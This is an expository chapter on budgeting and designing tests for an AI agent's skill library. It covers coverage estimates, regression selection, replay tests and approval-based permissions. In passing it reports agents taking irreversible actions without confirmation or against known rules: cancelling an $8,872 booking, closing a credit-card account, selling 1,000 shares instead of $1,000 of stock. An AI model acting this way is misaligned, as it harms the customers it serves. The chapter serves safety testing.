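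Aiming tests at a list of specific targets does at least spread the tests out. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AgentEval, which talks to a customer-service agent and maps the steps the agent takes. It then writes tests for points where the agent should stop and check something, such as a customer's identity. With at most 50 tests per agent, AgentEval covered between 39 and 46 different checks on average. It covered two to seven fewer when it wrote tests from only a summary of the map instead of specific steps to target.

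These tests found serious faults. An airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer changed their mind in the next message. A banking agent closed a credit-card account while a replacement card was in the post, even though it had just looked up the rule against doing so. People confirmed faults in 43 runs of these tests and in 43 runs of ordinary tests that replayed successful conversations, so the targeted tests were a useful addition but not clearly better at finding faults.

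### A target or a list of gaps

The easiest way to reach a coverage target is to add trivial tests. In the invented library, the agent could reach 100% skill coverage in as few as 120 runs by opening each of the 120 skills once on a simple task. But by the formula for clean records, a skill that passes a single run could still fail up to 95% of the time.

A target can also distort the tests. The message that finally triggered the Spanish hand-off almost explicitly requested it, and real customers may be less direct. Some items can't be covered at all, like the hand-offs that Kahani and Bagherzadeh's program listed as tools. Ordinary software has unreachable code too, and no general method can decide whether full coverage of a program is possible. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's scheme, a workflow with no hand-offs has 100% hand-off coverage before anyone runs a test.

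A list of gaps is more useful than a single coverage percentage. Suppose the run records for the invented library show that the agent opened 96 skills in at least 20 graded runs each, opened 17 in fewer runs and never opened the other seven. Skill coverage is 94%, but 24 skills have less evidence than the developer planned. The developer can then find out why the agent rarely or never opened each one. The description may be unclear, another skill may do the same job, or the test tasks may not need the skill.

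A developer can decide how to handle a gap in testing based on its cause and risk, without setting a target coverage percentage. A confusing description needs rewriting, and a duplicate can be removed. If neither tests nor users ever use a permission, withdrawing it does little harm and removes the need to test it. The developer may leave a note-formatting skill untested, but a payment skill needs either more test runs or a block on its use.

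### Estimating what nobody has seen

A list of gaps can include only what a person or program has identified. AgentEval, for instance, gets its information about an agent from 12 to 16 conversations. Its ordinary tests covered 95% of the airline agent's documented behaviours but only 72% of the banking agent's.

The run records give some idea of how much behaviour nobody has seen yet. Suppose the developer has records of 1,000 runs and notes the sequence of tools the agent called in each. If 40 sequences appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

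**chance that the next run shows a new sequence ≈ sequences seen once ÷ number of runs = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%.**

This works because exactly 40 of the 1,000 runs have a sequence that appears in none of the other 999. If the developer set aside one run at random, there would be a 4% chance that its sequence was missing from the rest, and the next run should have about the same chance of producing a new sequence.

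If another 20 sequences appeared exactly twice, the estimate's approximate 95% interval would be 2.3% to 5.7%. The estimate also helps the developer decide whether to continue testing. Another 100 runs would reveal about four new sequences, so at a dollar a run, each new sequence would cost around $25.

*AgentAssay* uses the same counts to estimate how many paths remain unseen. Its method, Chao1, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The estimated number is

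**(paths seen once)² ÷ (2 × paths seen twice) = 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40.**

If the developer has seen 100 different paths, the estimated total is 140 and path coverage is 71.4%. If the next run reveals a new path, the developer has seen 101 paths, 41 of them only once, and the estimated total rises to 143. Coverage falls to 70.6% even though the developer has done more testing. This breaks Weyuker's monotonicity axiom, but the drop is reasonable because finding a new path suggests that more remain.

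Marcel Böhme applied such estimates to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats each test input as an animal in a survey and each behaviour it triggers as a species. If every new kind of failure would also count as a new species, the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of failure. That condition isn't guaranteed to hold for agents. An agent can call the usual tools in the usual order and still pay the wrong account, so a 4% chance of a new sequence of tool calls does not mean that at most 4% of runs will fail.

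The developer could record more detail, such as whether each payment went to the right account, but this would make more runs unique and raise the estimate. Nearly every run would be unique if the record included every word the agent wrote, and the estimate would approach 100%, whereas recording only whether the agent called any tool would soon bring it to zero. The developer should record the differences that could matter to a user and keep the same definition from one release to the next.

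The estimate also applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the first 1,000. To learn about real use, the developer needs test tasks that resemble users' requests. The invented library's main tests aren't drawn this way, because they attempt each of 480 cases five times with the skill installed. A sequence that only one case triggers may then appear five times instead of once, which makes the estimate too low. Tests written to fill gaps cause a different error, because they produce rare sequences more often than users do.

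Session logs avoid both problems, because they record what users asked for and what the agent did. The developer can also compare the logs with the tests. Suppose the agent used a sequence of tools that no test had covered in 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen sessions. The tests then leave out about 12% of actual use, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 14%. The developer can read those 120 sessions to see what the agent was doing.

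## Choosing test tasks and deciding when to test again

The developer of the invented library has 480 test cases and will keep adding more to fill gaps. Running every case several times after every change would soon use up the budget, so the developer has to decide which cases to run and which changes justify new runs.

### Choosing tasks from an existing suite

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of picking test tasks for an agent without running the agent first. One was random choice. Seven came from conventional software testing and used features such as a task's length, wording or category. The other six picked the tasks that looked hardest, two with a formula and four with a language model's judgement. The researchers tried each method on ten public benchmarks, selecting 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks. Each benchmark had published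 results for 12 to 101 agents, so the researchers could compare each agent's score on the selected tasks with its score on all of them.

Category partition was the best of the fourteen methods at estimating success rates. It sorts tasks into categories using features known before any run. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, these features include the project, the length of the issue report and whether the report contains an error trace. The method then cycles through the categories, taking the longest remaining task from each, until it has enough tasks.

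The best method for finding failures was a form of judged difficulty, in which a language model reads each task and scores five aspects of it from 1 to 4. For a coding task, these are how hard the fault is to locate, how large a change it needs, how much reasoning the change takes, how complex the checks are and how hard the fault is to reproduce. The model doesn't see the answers or any agent's results. The agent then attempts the tasks with the highest combined scores.

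On SWE-bench Verified, category partition cut the cost of testing the agent GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47 by running 100 of the 500 tasks. Its estimate of the agent's success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows median results for 13 agents, again with 100 tasks. It includes round robin, which groups tasks with similar text and takes one from each group in turn.

| Method | Cost | Failures found | Cost per failure | Error in success rate |
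|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $45 | 27.4 | $1.64 | 3.3 points |
| Category partition | $47 | 29.0 | $1.62 | 1.8 points |
| Round robin | $57 | 40.7 | $1.40 | 14.0 points |
| Judged difficulty | $80 | 53.0 | $1.51 | 25.8 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, testing the tasks that a judge rated hardest found almost twice as many failures as testing randomly chosen tasks, but the results were useless for estimating the overall success rate. GPT 5.2 Codex solved 72.8% of all 500 tasks but only 47% of the 100 rated hardest. The advantage was smaller on the other nine benchmarks, where the method found 14% to 45% more failures than random choice.

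Hard tasks also cost more to run, so much of the advantage disappears when the budget is in dollars. On SWE-bench Verified, finding each failure cost $1.51 when tasks were chosen by judged difficulty and $1.64 when they were chosen at random, not counting about $8 for the judging. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, judged difficulty cost more, at $2.35 per failure compared with $1.95 for random choice. Choosing by judged difficulty is therefore most useful to a developer who is limited to a fixed number of runs or who wants to see as many failures as possible quickly.

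Category partition was sometimes less accurate than random choice. With 20% of the tasks, its median error was larger on three benchmarks: 13.8 points compared with 4.2 on USACO (competitive programming), 13.0 compared with 10.8 on TAU-bench (customer service), and 3.6 compared with 3.0 on SWE-Bench Pro. With 50% of the tasks, it also did worse than random choice on both benchmarks for which Asgari and colleagues reported costs. On SWE-bench Verified, its error rose from 1.8 to 2.8 points as the sample grew, while the error of random choice fell to 1.6.

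The way it picks tasks probably explains this. SWE-bench Verified has 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. A sample of 100 includes all 30 of these, so they make up 30% of the sample but only 6% of the benchmark. The method also takes the longest tasks in each category first, and these may be harder. On USACO, its sample contained 46 failures, compared with 37 in a typical random sample. Its good result on SWE-bench Verified may be partly luck, because all 13 agents' estimates came from the same 100 tasks. A developer who uses categories should pick tasks at random within each one and weight each category's results by its share of the benchmark.

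Estimating reliability and finding failures need different samples. A success rate should come from tasks that represent ordinary use, chosen at random or weighted to match it, while a search for failures should concentrate on tasks that look difficult. If the developer pools the two samples, the resulting rate won't describe either ordinary or hard tasks. A hard task may also have failed in the previous release, so finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more regressions.

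### Testing one agent again and again

The benchmarks above compare different agents, but a developer mostly tests successive versions of the same one. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 574 past runs of this benchmark, spanning 52 days. It set up each method on the first half of the runs and tested it on the second half.

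One method selects a fixed subset of questions. It estimates each question's difficulty from past results, sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into groups of about equal size and takes the middle question from each. The similar group sizes keep the subset representative, unlike a sample drawn from questions grouped by category.

Another was adaptive testing, which picks each question in light of the answers so far. In its simplest form, it assumes that

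**chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).**

After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the agent's ability and asks the question whose outcome is least certain, meaning the chance of passing is closest to 50%. At the end, it predicts the results of the questions it didn't ask. A more elaborate version estimates several abilities for the agent instead of one.

| Method | Average error with 100 questions | Average error with 200 questions |
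|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |
| Fixed subset | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |

She and Lin also tried reusing old results for questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed. With about 69% of the questions run, this gave an average error of 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of about the same size. A reused result can't reflect a change in the agent, so this method is most likely to go wrong when the agent has changed.

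The team adopted the fixed subset, although adaptive testing was more accurate. The questions in a fixed subset can run in parallel, and developers can compare results on the same questions across versions. The subset also worked for five other families of agents without adjustment, with an average error of 1.47 points on 200 questions. Difficulty estimates from a single day's 14 runs were almost as good as those from four weeks of runs.

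These errors are for the average score. The study did not measure how many regressions a subset misses, and a small subset could easily miss some. If an update breaks five of the 519 questions, the full score falls by about one point, which is less than the fixed 200-question subset's average error. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark periodically and setting up the subset again after any material change to the models, prompts, tools or harness.

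For the invented library, 200 cases chosen this way might estimate the average success rate to within one or two percentage points. But they would include fewer than two cases per skill, so a tester would learn almost nothing about any one skill.

### What each change invalidates

Four kinds of change can make an old test result unreliable. The table shows how much of the invented library each affects, assuming that retesting takes 40 runs for a skill and 20 for a pair, and that ten skills call the remote tool.

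| Change | What old results no longer show | Skills and pairs affected | Runs to retest them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited skill | How that skill works, alone or with others | 1 skill, 119 pairs | 2,420 |
| Changed remote tool | How the skills that call it work | 10 skills, 1,145 pairs | 23,300 |
| New neighbour (an added skill) | Whether the agent still picks the right skill when the new one is present | 1 new skill, 120 new pairs | 2,440 |
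| New model | How anything works | 120 skills, 7,140 pairs | 147,600 |

Retesting individual skills is feasible in every row, even after a change of model, which takes 4,800 runs. But a release that edits 12 skills affects 1,362 pairs, and testing them all would take 27,240 runs, which is too many. So the developer still has to choose pairs by risk and by how often users combine them, but can now leave out pairs in which nothing has changed.

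An old test result still has some value after a skill changes. If an edit only corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions, the skill will probably work as before, and a few runs may be enough to check. But a new set of instructions for making payments needs the full test.

### Why change analysis works poorly for skills

Developers of conventional software can often work out which tests an edit affects by using a program that records which parts of the code each test runs. After an edit, they repeat only the tests that ran the edited part. If the software always behaves the same way and the records are complete, the edit cannot change the results of the other tests.

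As She and Lin point out, it is not possible to tell directly from a change to an agent which questions it affects. For example, the agent sees the description of every installed skill from the start of a session, so editing one description can change the agent's behaviour on tasks that never load that skill.

Suppose the developer changes the description of an expenses skill from "fills in expense reports" to "handles receipts, invoices and payments". In one test case, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The agent used to open the invoice skill for this, but now it may open the expenses skill or neither. The agent never opened the expenses skill in earlier runs of this test, so a conventional tool would find no connection between the edit and the test, and would skip the test.

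The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Tank and Nama attributed some regressions to skill descriptions alone, and Yan and colleagues found that adding a second skill for the same job led agents to use the first in fewer runs. Both experiments added skills, and neither measured the effect of rewording an existing description.

The developer can still use run records if the rule depends on what changed. After an edit to a skill's instructions or scripts, the developer can repeat the cases in which the agent has ever opened the skill. This is a reasonable start, although it can miss a case in which the agent opens the skill for the first time. An edit to the name or description may affect every case that has the skill in its workspace. As a first check, the developer can ask the model which skill it would open for each of the 480 cases, before and after the edit, which takes 960 model calls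 and no full runs. Any case where the answer changes should get a full test. This check can be wrong, because agents sometimes choose differently in the middle of a job.

### Sampling groups of tests after a change

If nobody can tell in advance which tests a change affects, the developer can run a few of each kind and look for signs of trouble. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, describe a system that does this in three steps:

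1. It divides the test suite into groups of 5 to 19 tasks that the old version handled in similar ways and with mostly the same outcome.
2. It runs between one and four tasks from each group on the new version.
3. It predicts whether each group has got worse, improved or stayed the same, and ranks the groups so that developers look first at those most likely to have got worse.

The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench Verified with four real changes to a coding agent:

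| Change | Success rate before and after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The overall success rate rose after three of the four changes, but between 7 and 13 groups still got worse each time. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed these declines. The third change was small, mainly renaming the command for submitting finished work and clarifying when to use it, but results got worse in more than half of the groups.

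Some of these regressions are probably noise, because each task was run only once on each version and a group counted as worse if even one more of its tasks failed. The grouping makes noise more likely to show up as a regression, because many groups contained only tasks that the old version had passed, so their results could only stay the same or get worse.

CASPER's ranking was better than a random one after every change. Averaged over different cut-offs, it found 8% to 34% more of the regressed groups with one test per group, and 37% to 46% more with four. But four tests per group add up to 208 or 240 of the 500 tasks, and the random ranking used none of those results. Ranking groups by the number of new failures in the same runs would be a fairer baseline. Muse and colleagues also studied only changes to models and prompts, and leave changes to tools for future work.

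Test cases in a skill library are already grouped by skill. The developer can use CASPER's basic idea without its prediction software by running a few cases for every skill, then giving more runs to the skills that seem to have got worse.

### Admitting an edited skill

A developer can also test an edit before it enters the library. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, built a system in which a language model writes and edits skills for an agent, mostly for work with patient records. The system tests every proposed edit on up to 36 tasks, half of which the agent had previously failed and half of which it had passed. It runs these tasks with the current library and again with the edited one. It then counts F, the number of previously failed tasks that now pass, and R, the number of previously passed tasks that now fail. The edit can enter the library only if

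**(F after − F before) − (R after − R before) > 0** and **R after ≤ R before.**

The first condition requires a net gain. The second limits regressions, so an edit can't make up for breaking old tasks by fixing many new ones. If several edits meet both conditions, the system picks the one with the largest net gain.

On the MedAgentBench benchmark, skills written this way raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 40.6% to 88.8%. When Moll and colleagues removed the limit on regressions but still required a net gain, the agent reached 81.8%. When they applied one proposed edit after each batch of tasks without testing it, the agent reached 40.1%, which is no better than having no skills. The system admitted only 16% of proposed edits.

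Thirty-six tasks are still a small sample. If an edit breaks 5% of the tasks that used to work, there is a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸) that none of the 18 previously passed tasks will reveal it. The rule also compares totals, so an edit that repairs one test task and breaks another stays within the limit. In the experiments, doubling the number of tasks to 72 brought no further improvement, but the goal there was a better average result. A developer who wants to protect a payment task should include it in every test.

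The experiments also support retesting after a change of model or tool interface. GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 85.4% with a library it had written itself. With that same library, gpt-oss-120b reached only 76.0%, compared with 88.8% with its own. When the researchers moved the MedAgentBench skills to a benchmark with a different tool interface, gpt-oss-120b's success rate was 47.2%, compared with 51.5% without skills. That difference is within the variation between repeats, but the researchers found that the skills led the agent to write tool calls in the old format, which could explain it.

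For the invented library, testing one edit this way takes 72 runs, 36 before and 36 after. Testing 12 edits separately takes 864.

### Replaying old failures

Some retests need few or no live runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A developer can later replay the run, taking some steps from the recording and executing others live with new code.

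In one example, an agent told to sell about $1,000 of stock instead sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then makes the ordering tool reject any order above a set value. To test the limit, Chronicle replays the model's recorded mistake and runs the new version of the tool live. The test passes only if the tool blocks the order. An ordinary rerun might not test the limit, because the model might not repeat its mistake.

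On all six recorded incidents, the tests failed with the original tool and passed both with the repaired tool and after harmless edits. Chawla and Koul then planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. Another 110 could not have affected the result with the recorded inputs. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, and none let the unsafe action through. Each recording contains only one input, so testing that a tool blocks an order for 1,000 shares shows little about how it handles an order for 50.

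Chawla and Koul designed the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models, so their results show that the method can work, but not how many faults it would catch in a real product. Replay suits changes to tools, permission checks and other ordinary code, but it can't test a new model or a new skill description, because the recording fixes the model's decisions. The developer of the invented library could turn every past payment error into a replay test and run all these tests after each change to the payment tool, without using any of the 6,000 runs.

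### Tools that change without notice

A developer knows when a skill in the library changes, but another company may run a remote tool and update it at any time. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed but the names did not. For 370 servers, the address moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server.

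These figures don't show how often the tools themselves changed, because the registry stores a description of each server but not the tool definitions that the model reads. Many of the silent changes were new wording in a listing, which may not have affected any agent. A tool can also behave differently without any change to its listing, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A developer can't rely on release notes or the registry to trigger these retests. Kraishan recommends that clients record the host and the exact package version, and alert the user if either changes. The developer can also save each server's list of tools, with their descriptions and schemas, and have a program compare it with the current list every day. If a tool has changed, the skills that call it need a new test. To catch changes in behaviour, the program can send each tool a few fixed requests in a sandbox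 and compare the replies with earlier ones. These checks don't require the agent, so they use no runs.

### Dividing the budget

The evidence suggests three uses for the 6,000 runs. A fixed regression set shows whether the library has got better or worse overall. The developer can use change-triggered tests to look for damage where they expect it, and random checks to look for damage elsewhere. The following plan is for a release that keeps the same model, edits 12 skills and includes one changed remote tool that ten other skills call.

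| Part | Tests | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | All 480 cases, three times each | 1,440 |
| Change-triggered tests | 12 edited skills, with and without each skill | 480 |
| | 36 tasks before and after each of the 12 edits | 864 |
| | 10 skills that call the changed tool, with and without each skill | 400 |
| | 60 pairs that include a changed skill or the changed tool | 1,200 |
| | Follow-up of failures | 116 |
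| Random checks | Tasks chosen at random from session logs | 1,500 |
| Total | | 6,000 |

About a quarter of the runs go to the fixed set, half to the changes and a quarter to random checks. None of the studies tested such a split, so these shares are a judgement.

The fixed set can be fairly small because it is mainly used to compare averages. If the agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, 1,440 runs per release would probably reveal a drop of about three percentage points. Much more testing with this set would probably reveal little else, since old tests tend to find few new faults, as they did on Amland's banking project. Authors may also edit a skill until it passes these particular cases, so the developer should replace some of the cases from time to time.

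The random checks provide the estimate of reliability because they are the only runs that match what users ask for. With 1,500 runs, the developer could estimate a success rate near 90% to within about 1.5 points. Spreading the checks over the weeks before a release, for example 150 a week for ten weeks, could also reveal changes that nobody noticed. If a remote tool broke and caused 5% of requests to fail, that would add about seven failures to the usual 15 in a week, enough to prompt an investigation. A fault that affected 1% of requests would add only one or two a week and might take most of the ten weeks to stand out.

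A new model needs a different plan because it effectively changes every skill. Testing with and without each of the 120 skills would take 4,800 runs and leave 1,200 for everything else. An approach similar to CASPER's uses fewer runs. The developer first runs the fixed set, which gives each skill 12 runs, and then looks more closely at any skill that fails three or more times. If the runs are independent, this rule would catch 92% of skills whose success rate had fallen from 90% to 60%, but only 44% of those that had fallen to 80%. It would also flag about 13 of the 120 skills by chance if none had changed. With 1,500 runs set aside for random checks, the remaining 3,060 are enough to give 30 skills about 100 runs each, half with the skill and half without. Some of those 30 places should go to payment skills and others with large potential losses, even if they passed all 12 runs.

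The developer can record which part of the plan finds each regression first and use that record to adjust the shares after a few releases. If the random checks keep finding regressions in skills that no trigger covered, the triggers are too narrow. The developer should then widen them or move runs from the change-triggered tests to the random checks.

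## Should the evaluation budget limit what is deployed?

So far, the developer of the invented library has taken the 120 skills as given and spread 6,000 runs over them. The developer could instead set a testing standard first and deploy only as many skills as the budget can test to it. This limit is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on how the developer treats combinations of skills. It therefore makes more sense to limit which skills can work together, and what they can do without approval, than to limit the number of skills.

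### How many skills 6,000 runs can support

As before, suppose each skill needs 40 runs and each pair that needs testing takes 20. If N is the number of skills and f is the share of pairs that need testing, the library fits the budget when

**40N + 20 × f × N(N − 1) ÷ 2 ≤ 6,000.**

| Pairs that need testing | Limit with 6,000 runs | Limit with 12,000 runs | Limit with 60,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
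| None | 150 skills | 300 skills | 1,500 skills |
| 22.25%, the flag rate on ClawHub | 44 skills | 65 skills | 155 skills |
| All | 23 skills | 33 skills | 75 skills |

With 6,000 runs, a developer who tests no pairs could add 30 skills to the library of 120. One who tests the flagged pairs would have to remove 76, and one who tests every pair would have to remove 97.

A better list of pairs can save more runs than removing skills. In the earlier example where users had combined only 300 pairs, testing the flagged ones took 1,340 runs. That would bring the total for the whole library to 6,140 runs, only 140 over the budget.

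The standard for single skills also affects the limit. Requiring 299 clean runs per skill, enough to bound the failure rate at 1%, would reduce the limit to 20 skills even if the developer tested no pairs and made no runs without the skill. The limits in the table also leave no runs for random checks. Setting aside 1,500 runs for those checks would lower the 6,000-run limits to 112, 37 and 19 skills.

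### What registries and platforms limit now

Public registries don't limit their listings to what they can evaluate. The official MCP Registry removes illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't function, but it keeps servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. It leaves stricter checks to other registries and tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

ClawHub scans skills and has an automated judge assess the results, but the judge doesn't run the skill. Cost is one likely reason. Testing 85,000 listings 40 times each would take 3.4 million runs, or about $3.4 million at a dollar a run.

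Anthropic tests some of the connectors (MCP servers that users can link to Claude) in its directory. It scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Listings flagged as highly useful may get a slower "Verified" review, in which reviewers test every tool. This is one way to allocate testing by expected use. But developers can change a connector's tools after review, and Anthropic warns that verification is not a security audit or a guarantee of performance.

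OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which can contain skills, MCP connections or both. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer whose plugin has an MCP connection must supply five test cases in which the plugin should act and three in which it should not. After publication, OpenAI scans the MCP server daily. New tools stay unavailable until they pass the scan, and if a scan flags a change to an existing tool, the old description stays in use. A failed check can therefore hold back one tool without blocking the rest of the plugin.

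Both companies deal with some of the most expensive failures by excluding software that could cause them. Anthropic doesn't normally accept software that transfers money, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also prohibit plugins that do so. They therefore don't have to show through testing that wrong payments are extremely rare.

To reduce problems between listed items, OpenAI also requires each tool to work without calling another plugin, and Anthropic prohibits descriptions that conflict with other software in its directories. These rules should prevent some interaction failures, but a reviewer who checks one submission at a time can't tell how that submission will behave alongside thousands of others.

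Platforms limit how many tools or skills an agent can have at once. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reported in 2025 that OpenAI allowed 128 tools and suggested fewer than 20 for better accuracy. OpenAI now recommends fewer than ten functions in each group of tools, to save tokens and improve performance. Anthropic's API accepted up to eight skills per request in 2025 and now accepts up to 20, which raises the number of possible pairs of skills in a request from 28 to 190.

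A search function allows much larger catalogues. Anthropic's tool search supports up to 10,000 tools and by default loads at most five per search. A catalogue of that size contains about 50 million pairs, but each search loads only a few of them. Loaded tools stay available in later turns, so a long session can accumulate combinations that no single search would produce. Where the documentation gives reasons for these limits, they concern accuracy, speed and context size. An agent can therefore stay within every limit and still have an untested combination of tools.

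### A strict limit on the library

Without a limit, the number of untested combinations grows without anyone deciding to accept them. Adding a 121st skill to the invented library seems to require 40 runs, but it also creates 120 new pairs, and testing the 27 or so that would be flagged takes another 540. The person who approves the skill may never see the 540 figure. If the developer adds one skill a week for a year, the library grows from 120 skills to 172, and the number of pairs more than doubles, from 7,140 to 14,706.

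A strict limit makes developers notice when a library outgrows its testing budget, because they have to remove a skill or pay for more runs before adding another. Developers can remove some skills with almost no loss, since large libraries tend to contain duplicates and skills that agents never open. A smaller library can also help agents find the right skill.

Skill authors can meet a limit without testing well. In a survey of skill libraries, Li notes that tests that run a skill are precise but narrow, and that authors can learn to satisfy a language-model judge's marking scheme. Five successful test cases, the number OpenAI requests, would still allow a failure rate of 45% by the formula for clean records. Authors can also evade a limit on the number of skills by merging four small ones into one large one. Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit a similar tactic with tools. Anthropic rejects a single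 tool that can both read and change data, and OpenAI doesn't allow a generic tool to run operations that reviewers haven't seen separately.

A limit also delays useful skills, especially those that people seldom need. *Learning by Doing* (2026), which describes a system that writes skills from an agent's verified runs, points out that one success may be the only evidence about a rare procedure for a long time. If the system waits for several more successes, the agent has to work without the skill until then.

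Unreliable tests add to the delay. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes repeated rejections over test cases that had passed in the developer's own tests. The thread doesn't show why the results differed, but chance alone could produce such a rejection. A plugin that handles each of eight cases correctly 95% of the time, independently, will pass all eight in only 66% of reviews.

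If a developer withholds a skill, users may also turn to a worse substitute. Anthropic's users can add a connector by its web address even if the company has never reviewed it. Suppose the withheld skill would fail in 2% of uses and an unvetted substitute fails in 8%. If more than a quarter of the uses move to the substitute, withholding the skill increases the total number of failures. An employer can partly prevent this by restricting who can add tools, but a developer who sells to individuals has no such control. In a business workspace, for example, only owners and administrators can add custom MCP apps, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*.

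A limit on runs addresses some of these objections better than a limit on the number of skills. The developer could require 299 runs for each of the 12 skills with the largest potential losses, which would take 3,588 runs and leave about 22 for each of the other 108. Merging two skills would not reduce testing if the merged skill needed as many runs as the two originals combined. This kind of limit is fairer but harder to enforce, because the developer would still have to judge how many runs each skill needs and whether the tasks were good.

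### Permissions that depend on testing

The developer can also release an untested skill but limit what it can do without a person's approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes four levels of verification that determine when an agent can take irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a remote file.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions on the skill's declared list |
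|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person must approve each one |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has read the skill and vouches that it does only what it declares | Run automatically |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents told to cause damage | Run automatically, with a check during the session |
| Formal | A program has proved that the skill does only what it declares | Run automatically, with the same check |

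Actions need no approval at any level if the software can undo them. Metere's rules are inconsistent about irreversible actions outside the list, which are blocked in one passage and sent for approval in another. An agent can't raise a skill's level during a session, and any edit to a tested skill invalidates its test result.

Metere argues that if people have to approve every irreversible action, they will soon approve them all without reading. Verification reduces the number of requests, so people can pay attention to those that remain. In this scheme, however, most of the reduction comes before any testing, because the agent stops asking about declared actions as soon as a reviewer has vouched for the skill.

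The test also measures something narrower than reliability. It compares what changed in a set of files with a log of the actions the system approved and carried out. Metere planted four kinds of fault in simulated runs, including actions that bypassed approval and actions on the wrong target, and the comparison caught every one. But it checks only the type of action and its target, so it would miss a payment of the wrong amount to the right account or a report with false figures saved in the right place. For the invented library, the developer should therefore also require ordinary test runs before letting a skill act without approval.

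Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, give some idea of how often people would have to respond. They gave an agent documentation for skills from ClawHub and asked it to install each skill and confirm that it worked. Their company's software checked every command. Across 53 skills, it stopped the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. It held the command for approval 148 times and blocked it the other 22.

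Ordinary shell commands accounted for 145 of the 170 interruptions. If the operator let these run unattended, 25 would remain, or 0.5 per skill. Taneja and Weber calculated this from the original runs and did not rerun the experiment under the looser policy. They also chose skills whose documentation included a high-risk action, and each run had at most four turns. The results therefore show that a policy can remove most interruptions during installation, but they do not show how many a user would face in a day's work.

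Approval costs grow with use, while the cost of testing a skill before a release does not. An approval that takes 30 seconds of a person's time at $40 an hour costs about 33 cents. Testing a skill on its own costs about $40, so testing is cheaper if the skill performs more than about 120 irreversible actions between releases. For a skill that performs 10,000, approvals would cost about $3,300. Testing can replace approvals only if 40 runs provide enough evidence to stop requiring them, which they don't for large payments.

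Approvals could also serve as evidence. Taneja and Weber propose that an agent earn permission for a type of action through consecutive clean approvals. An operator would require 59 in a row to tolerate a failure rate of 5% at 95% confidence. Each rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approval decisions on average. At a failure rate of 1%, their formula gives about 81.

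Because the count resets, however, even an agent that fails 10% of the time will eventually get through 59 actions in a row cleanly, after about 5,000 approvals on average. The 95% confidence therefore applies to any single attempt at a clean series, not to the whole process. Taneja and Weber acknowledge another weakness, that the count covers only actions a person has reviewed. A clean record may partly reflect a careful reviewer, who will no longer be there once the agent has permission. Their software never grants permission for the most serious actions, such as running code downloaded from the internet, however good the record.

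### Smaller workspaces instead of a smaller library

Most of the 7,140 pairs in the invented library matter only because a user could install any two skills together. The developer could prevent this by dividing the 120 skills into 24 fixed workspaces of five. Each workspace contains ten pairs, so the library as a whole has 240 possible pairs instead of 7,140. About 54 of the 240 would be flagged. Testing everything then takes

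4,800 + 54 × 20 = 5,880 runs.

All 120 skills stay available, and the developer tests every skill alone and every flagged pair that can occur. If all workspaces are the same size, the budget allows at most five skills in each. Workspaces of six would contain 300 pairs, about 67 of them flagged, which would raise the total to 6,140 runs. If the developer tested every pair instead of only the flagged ones, the budget would cover only workspaces of two.

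Later releases also need far fewer test runs. If a release edits 12 skills, each with only four neighbours, at most 48 pairs change, and about 11 of those would be flagged. Testing the edited skills and the flagged pairs takes about 700 runs. In an undivided library, the same edits would affect 1,362 pairs, and testing the flagged ones would take over 6,000 runs.

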